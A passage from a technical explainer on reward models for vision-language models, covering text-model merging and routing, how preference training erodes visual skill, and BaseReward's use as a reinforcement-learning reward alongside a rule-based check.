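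Averaging a text model's scores into judgments about images may cause errors, because the text model cannot detect when an answer contradicts the picture, and its influence grows with the size of its score gaps. If an image-trained model scores the correct answer 0.4 higher and the text model scores the wrong one 0.6 higher, the wrong answer's average score is 0.1 higher. Merging the weights could at least let the text model's preferences depend on the image.

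#### Separate models for text and images

Zhang and colleagues advise keeping a separate text reward model, which implies that the system should choose a reward model according to the input. Since image pairs did not improve their VLM's judgments of text, a single model for all inputs would cost more to train and still do worse on questions without images. Xiaomi's VLM, MiMo-VL, already uses two reward models in this way.

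If routing sends each question entirely to one model, the two models' scores don't have to be on the same scale. During reinforcement learning, the system ranks several answers to the same question, so it never compares a text score with an image score. A developer who compares rewards across questions would first have to put both models' scores on a common scale.

Skywork-VL Reward suggests that the loss from using a single model can be small. It scores 90.1% on RewardBench, against 93.1% for the best text-only reward models of similar size that Wang and colleagues tested. Its text data were 80,000 heavily filtered pairs. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same backbone and far more data, scored 80.9% on that benchmark. The quality of the text pairs may matter more here than having a vision encoder.

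### Preference training can erode visual skill

Training on image preferences can damage the visual abilities that make a VLM worth using as a reward model. The best evidence comes from reward models that score a generated image against its prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tested whether these models could pick the correct one of two captions for an image. The captions differ in objects, positions or counts, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

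HPSv3 is a reward model made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1.3 million preference pairs. Training raised its accuracy on human preferences from 56.6% to 66.8% but lowered its average accuracy on the caption tests from 89.4% to 76.5%. On Winoground, where the two captions use the same words in a different order, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 66.9%.

The researchers then trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 VLM themselves and tried several ways to prevent the loss of visual skill. Training fewer layers, or restricting the weight changes to a small number of directions, preserved slightly more visual skill but lost some preference accuracy. Fine-tuning the model's probability of answering "Yes" to a question about the image, instead of adding a reward head, preserved most of the skill but lowered preference accuracy by about two points.

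Averaging the trained weights with the original ones also failed. Preference accuracy was highest with no averaging. Visual accuracy was lower than linear interpolation between the two endpoints would give, especially when the average was mostly original weights. A mismatch between the trained reward head and a mostly untrained backbone would produce that pattern, so the result is also relevant to merged reward models, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

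Changing the training data worked. The researchers added about 37,000 pairs that show one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, roughly a quarter of the final mixture. Preference accuracy stayed at 66.3%, and average visual accuracy rose from 78.4% to 85.3%, practically the same as before preference training. Counting accuracy rose above the original model's, but accuracy on one test of spatial relations fell to 74.5%, from 78.9% without the added pairs and 87.3% originally.

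#### Does this apply to reward models that judge answers?

Preference pairs for image generation usually contain two images, and a model can learn to pick the prettier one without checking the prompt. Pairs of answers about an image already share the image, so that shortcut is not available. However, the answers differ in style and length, which gives the model a different one. Write $a(y)$ for the average score an answer would receive over many images, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the rest of its score. The gap between two answers is then

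$$\big[a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big] + \big[\tilde r(x,y_w)-\tilde r(x,y_l)\big]$$

The first bracket depends only on the text, and the second depends on how well each answer fits the image. A text reward model has only the first. Training on image pairs can teach the second, but it can also lower the loss by improving the first, particularly if one model wrote most of the rejected answers. The counterpart of the added caption pairs would be one answer shown with two images, only one of which makes it true. The first bracket would then cancel because the text is the same for both images.

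It is unclear whether preference training weakens the visual ability of models that judge answers. BaseReward scores 92% on hallucination pairs, which suggests that it still uses the image, but that test resembles its training data. Comparing caption test scores before and after preference training would measure any loss more directly.

### BaseReward as a training signal

Zhang and colleagues also used BaseReward in reinforcement learning, the main purpose of a reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions with known answers about charts, fine visual detail and reasoning. The VLM generated eight answers per question, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

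They compared four rewards. The rule-based reward gives 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 otherwise. BaseReward's own score and R1-Reward's judgments are the second and third. The hybrid reward combines the rule with BaseReward:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the reference}\\ \sigma(r(x,y)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The next table shows five of their nine measures. MMBench is a general test of VLMs, and the perception score comes from MME-RealWorld, which uses detailed real-world images. LLaVA-Wild and WildVision test open-ended conversation about images.

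| Reward | MMBench | Perception | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.7 | 45.2 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 78.1 | 45.5 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| Rule only | 77.6 | 45.7 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| BaseReward only | 78.0 | 46.4 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Hybrid | 78.6 | 48.3 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

BaseReward helped most in conversation, where no reference answer can capture everything that makes a reply good. The VLM scored slightly lower on MathVista after training with BaseReward than before, and the simple rule did better. The hybrid scored best or tied for best on eight of the nine measures. Most gains are a few points or less, and the paper gives one result per reward, so the small differences may not be reliable.

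The paper says BaseReward beats R1-Reward on every benchmark, but its figures show R1-Reward slightly ahead on MMBench and MathVista. The stronger argument for BaseReward is speed. R1-Reward compares answers in pairs, and Zhang and colleagues ran it on both orders of every pair, so eight answers take 56 written judgments, while BaseReward needs eight scores.

One weakness of the hybrid formula is that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores. If the scores were around 10, the sigmoid would turn them all into nearly 1, and a wrong answer would get almost as much reward as a correct one. A developer who copies the formula should first check the range of the scores, and perhaps subtract their average.

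These results came from a reward model trained on 2.8 million pairs, and no one has published a comparable test of a merged model.

### When each route makes sense

An existing reward model is the cheapest sensible choice for most developers who need to score answers about images. Skywork-VL Reward is public, has 7 billion parameters and beats every published merge on VL-RewardBench. Building a new model makes sense when the available ones don't capture a preference that matters, such as a company's own rules for how its assistant should answer.

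Merging suits a developer who has those preferences in a text reward model but no image pairs to train on. The VLM must share an ancestor with that reward model, and its language layers must have changed little since, which so far means Llama 3.2 Vision. The merged model may be good enough to filter image descriptions for invented objects. It needs testing on labelled examples of the actual task before use, because some merges did worse than random choice at picking answers to questions about text in photographs. For VLMs whose developers trained the language layers together with the vision encoder, such as the Qwen models, training on multimodal preference data looks like the better option, given the merging results so far.

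Text initialization is the better choice when a team has a few thousand image pairs, plenty of text preferences, and enough computing power for a long training run. In RoVRM and MSRL, 5,000 image examples gave most of the benefit of much larger sets. The text stage helps most with preferences that do not depend on the picture. The VLM can come from any family.

Training directly on multimodal preferences makes sense when existing image pairs resemble the intended use, especially if the reward model must catch invented details. Now that public datasets are as large as MMPR, a shortage of pairs is no longer a general reason to avoid this method, though it can still be one in specialized fields with few labelled images. Text pairs are worth including too, since they improved general preference judgments and required few extra resources. If many of the questions have no image, a separate text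 reward model should handle those.

For mathematics and other questions with checkable answers, the developer should compare each answer with the reference answer and use a reward model only for what that comparison cannot judge.
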